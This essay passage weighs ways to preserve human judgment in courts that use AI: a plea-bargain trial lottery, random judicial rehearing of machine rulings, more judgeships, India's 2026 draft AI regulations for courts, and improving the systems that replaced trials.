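A legislature could provide that only a judge, not an AI system, may send someone to prison or take away a child, whatever the parties agree. This would stop people from bargaining away the judge's decision, but Connecticut's four-minute divorce hearings suggest that it would not make the judge think about the case. An overloaded court could comply by having judges sign machine drafts, and litigants would wait longer for what was really a machine's ruling.

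A ban of this kind suits a few grave decisions that judges have time to make properly. In a £10,000 claim, it could force a claimant who needs the money for rent to wait for a judge she doesn't want.

### A trial lottery

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues propose keeping plea bargaining but sending a small, randomly selected share of the resulting cases to a jury. After accepting a guilty plea, the judge would run a program to determine whether the case was selected. The judge would seal the plea so that the jurors did not learn of it. The jury would try only the charges in the plea, and a convicted defendant could not receive a longer sentence than the plea would have brought. An acquitted defendant would go free. The state would pay for the defense.

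One proposal is for juries to decide perhaps 5 or 10 percent of cases. It would set a quota for cases chosen by lottery rather than for trials overall, because prosecutors and judges could meet an overall quota by taking easy cases to trial.

The first claimed benefit is fairer bargaining. A prosecutor has so many cases that losing one matters little to her, and she can drop a weak case at almost any time before the verdict, so she risks little by bluffing. The lottery would make some of her bluffs riskier, but it would have only a slight effect on sentences. If the man in the earlier example pleaded guilty for two years and the lottery chose him, his expected sentence would fall to 0.8 years. But if the lottery chose one plea in twenty, his expected sentence at the time of the deal would fall only from 2 years to 1.94, and the prosecutor could cancel that out by asking for about three more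 weeks. Any substantial change in bargaining would have to come from prosecutors' dislike of losing in public.

The second benefit, an audit of police and prosecutors, is more convincing. Suppose a police officer lies in twenty cases a year and all twenty defendants plead guilty. If the lottery chooses one plea in twenty, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them goes to trial, and the officer cannot know which. The trials would also show which kinds of evidence persuade juries, and defendants could use this when they bargain. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that research on tax audits is mixed, and some studies find that people comply less after an audit.

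The third benefit is that jurors, lawyers and judges get practice. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote the former prosecutor Frederick Hafetz, who writes that federal prosecutors used to try more than twenty cases in three or four years and now often try no more than one a year.

The added workload would be substantial but not unreasonable. In the year to September 2025, 1,555 federal defendants went to trial. Trying 5 percent of the federal defendants who pleaded guilty that year would have added about 3,760 more, or five or six extra trials a year for each judgeship.

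Some defendants would hate to be chosen for trial. A trial might force a man's family to testify, or keep him in jail for months when his plea would have released him. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues consider letting defendants opt out freely, only for a good reason, or not at all, and do not settle on one. Free opt-outs would be kinder, but judges and prosecutors who wanted to avoid a trial could pressure defendants to use them, and the remaining cases would no longer be a random sample. If opting out were not allowed, a defendant who just wanted to go home might make no effort to win.

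The lottery also leaves the trial penalty in place for anyone who refuses a plea deal, and it does not test the threats that lead others to accept one. Prosecutors charged Aaron Swartz, an internet activist accused of downloading millions of academic articles without permission, with thirteen felonies carrying up to 35 years in prison. They offered him deals for no more than six months. If he had accepted and the lottery had chosen him, a jury would have considered only the charges in the deal, and prosecutors would not have had to justify threatening him with 35 years. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues considered having juries try every charge that prosecutors had threatened, but rejected the idea because courts would need more hearings to decide what counted as a threat.

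### Random rehearing of machine rulings

A court could check machine rulings by choosing 1 percent of cases at random after the machine has decided them and having a judge hear those cases from the beginning, without seeing the machine's ruling.

Civil cases need a different safeguard from the cap on punishment, because a new ruling that helps one party hurts the other. The court could protect both by paying any difference. Suppose the machine awards a tenant £2,000 and the judge awards £5,000. The landlord would still pay £2,000, and public funds would cover the other £3,000. If the judge awarded nothing, the tenant would keep the £2,000 and the court would refund the landlord. Neither party could lose money because their case was chosen, and both would have a reason to argue it well.

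If the machine decided 100,000 cases a year, judges would rehear 1,000. If they disagreed with the machine in 80 of these, the disagreement rate across all its cases would probably be between 6 and 10 percent. Judges also disagree with each other, so this would not be an error rate. A second judge could hear some of the same cases to show how much disagreement is normal. The rehearings would also give developers recent human rulings made without machine drafts, which they need to detect drift in a model.

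Rehearing a small sample of cases would give few judges regular practice. If a judge can hear 500 cases a year, a court with 100,000 cases would need 200 judges to decide them all, but only two to rehear 1,000 of them and twenty to rehear 10 percent. A court that wanted to preserve a body of experienced judges would therefore need a much larger sample than one that only wanted to measure the machine's performance.

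Appeals are a more familiar check than human review of a random sample of cases. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023) discusses a proposal to replace lower-court judges, such as those in England's county courts, with software and keep human judges for appeals. The lower courts would be faster, and experienced judges would still develop the law. But people appeal only if they suspect a mistake and can afford to challenge it, whereas a random sample would also include people who didn't know anything was wrong. It is also unclear how appeal judges would gain experience once software had taken over the lower courts.

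### Paying for more judges

More judges would shorten the wait for a human decision and give each judge more time to check a draft. But money can add only so much capacity quickly. Arbel, cited by Curl and colleagues, estimates that even spending all US civil legal aid money on the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30 percent. With that increase, each case would get about 65 percent as much of a judge's time as it does now if litigation doubled, which is the low end of Arbel's forecast, and 26 percent if litigation grew fivefold.

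Arbel calculates that even a sum that pays for the whole country's civil legal aid would not keep up with a doubling of federal cases. State courts hear far more cases than federal ones. Moving legal aid money to the courts would also be a bad idea because legal aid programs already turn away 1.8 million people a year for lack of resources.

Politics also limits the number of judges. Only Congress can create more lifetime federal judgeships, and *Pro Se Automation* notes that their number has grown only modestly for decades.

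The history of the jury suggests that more court capacity would not be enough on its own, even if legislators paid for it. When the caseload of Connecticut's superior courts fell sharply in the early 1970s, trials did not become more common. Defendants still had the same reasons to plead guilty. More judges would help most if combined with a cap on sentences or waiting times, because the cap would give people a reason to go before them.

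### Rules for judges who use AI

None of these measures would stop a judge from signing a machine's draft without weighing the case. To prevent that, courts need rules about how judges work. The most detailed attempt so far, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*, is the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*. The regulations, which the court published in draft on June 3, 2026, would apply to every court and tribunal in the country.

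The draft bans some uses, and no authority could relax the bans. Courts could not reach a judgment through an algorithm alone. AI could advise on a verdict or sentence only if a judge evaluated the question independently. Courts could not use AI risk scores at all, whether to set bail, predict reoffending or assess a witness's credibility. They also could not use AI to monitor judges continuously unless another law authorized it. This would probably rule out alerts like those FaXin sends when a Chinese judge departs from its recommendation.

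Other parts of the draft push courts toward AI, and one heading reads "Innovation over Restraint". Every court would have to look for tools that reduce delay or improve access to justice. Anyone who refused to allow a tool would have to give written reasons, while those who adopted one would have to give reasons only for uses outside an approved list.

Courts would have to tell the parties when an AI tool materially helped with case management, document analysis or judicial administration in a way that might affect their case. Lawyers would have to declare any use of AI in their filings. This goes further than the guidance in England or New Zealand. But the draft does not require judges to write their own reasons, and a judge who skimmed AI-written reasons before signing them could claim that she had not relied on the algorithm "alone". Courts would have to publish yearly reports on their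 AI systems, audits and incidents, but not on how often judges rejected the systems' proposals.

The rules are not yet in force. The Supreme Court of India took comments until July 15, and each provision will apply only once the relevant chief justice sets a date for it. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that an association of Supreme Court advocates urged caution about using AI in the courts. In late November, the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft. It also reported that Kerala's High Court had already made an AI tool compulsory for recording witness testimony across the state, and that many judges were using AI for research and for dictating orders.

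Disclosure would let litigants object to a machine's role, but it would not necessarily preserve human decisions. Defendants who accept plea bargains know that no jury will hear their case, yet trials have still declined. Disclosure helps most where litigants can act on it, for example by asking for a different judge without losing their place in the queue.

A duty to give one's own reasons could be stricter than India's draft. Before asking for an AI draft, a judge could write a short note saying who should win and why, which the court could time-stamp and keep. If each note took ten minutes, a Brazilian judge who issues 8.6 rulings a day would spend almost an hour and a half a day on them. She could still be persuaded to change her mind, since many of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment changed sides after forming a view. But the notes would show how often she did so after seeing the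 AI draft, which nobody can tell from the final ruling.

It is uncertain whether such rules would make judges overrule machines more often. Kentucky's 2011 law pushed judges toward following risk scores, and much of that effect faded. The experiments in Wisconsin and Utah tested how seeing a recommendation affects judges, not whether a rule can make them better at rejecting a bad one.

### Improving what replaced the trial

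If Ortman is right that policymakers will not adopt reforms that add many trials, neither the lottery nor a strict cap on trial sentences has much chance. He therefore uses the economic theory of the second best to ask what the best criminal justice system without trials would look like. According to that theory, when one part of an ideal arrangement is out of reach, keeping the other parts as they would be in the ideal can make matters worse, and something normally undesirable may help.

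Expense already keeps most civil cases from reaching trial. Ortman imagines making criminal cases similarly expensive for both sides, with more pretrial motions, more exchange of evidence and more chances to appeal before the trial is over. Both sides would then want to settle, so legislators could get rid of draconian sentences, overlapping charges and punitive jailing before trial without causing a flood of trials.

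The extra work might burden a public defender with too many clients more than it would the prosecutor. Ortman offers the scheme only as a thought experiment. He finds the result unacceptable, though plausibly better than the present system, and hopes the thought experiment will persuade people to bring trials back. He thinks trials stay rare for political reasons, which can change.

The counterpart for AI is to accept that machines will decide many cases and to improve those decisions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a modest version, a tool that Stanford researchers and the main trial court in Los Angeles are developing for debt cases. The tool checks whether a creditor has met each legal requirement, points to the evidence and flags cases likely to contain errors, but staff attorneys and judges still decide. Several judges there are considering a stricter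 reading of the hearsay rules, which would take longer to check by hand. If the tool makes that reading practical, the court will have used some of the time it saves to raise its standards. By contrast, American prosecutors seem to have used the time they saved through plea bargains to bring more cases.

Better software is a clear improvement for a debtor who would otherwise lose without anyone examining the claim. But it also weakens the argument for paying a judge in contested cases, which could make it harder to return to human judges, even though they would be a better solution than software.

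The value of an audit depends heavily on who does it. India's draft would require courts to audit each of their AI systems in-house at least once a year, and would bar them from giving outsiders the code or data to examine elsewhere. A court that had chosen a system and saved money by using it would then be responsible for judging it. Random rehearing would be a better test, because it would compare the machine's rulings with those of judges who had not seen them. It would also give legislators who no longer valued human judgment for its own sake a practical reason to keep funding some of it.
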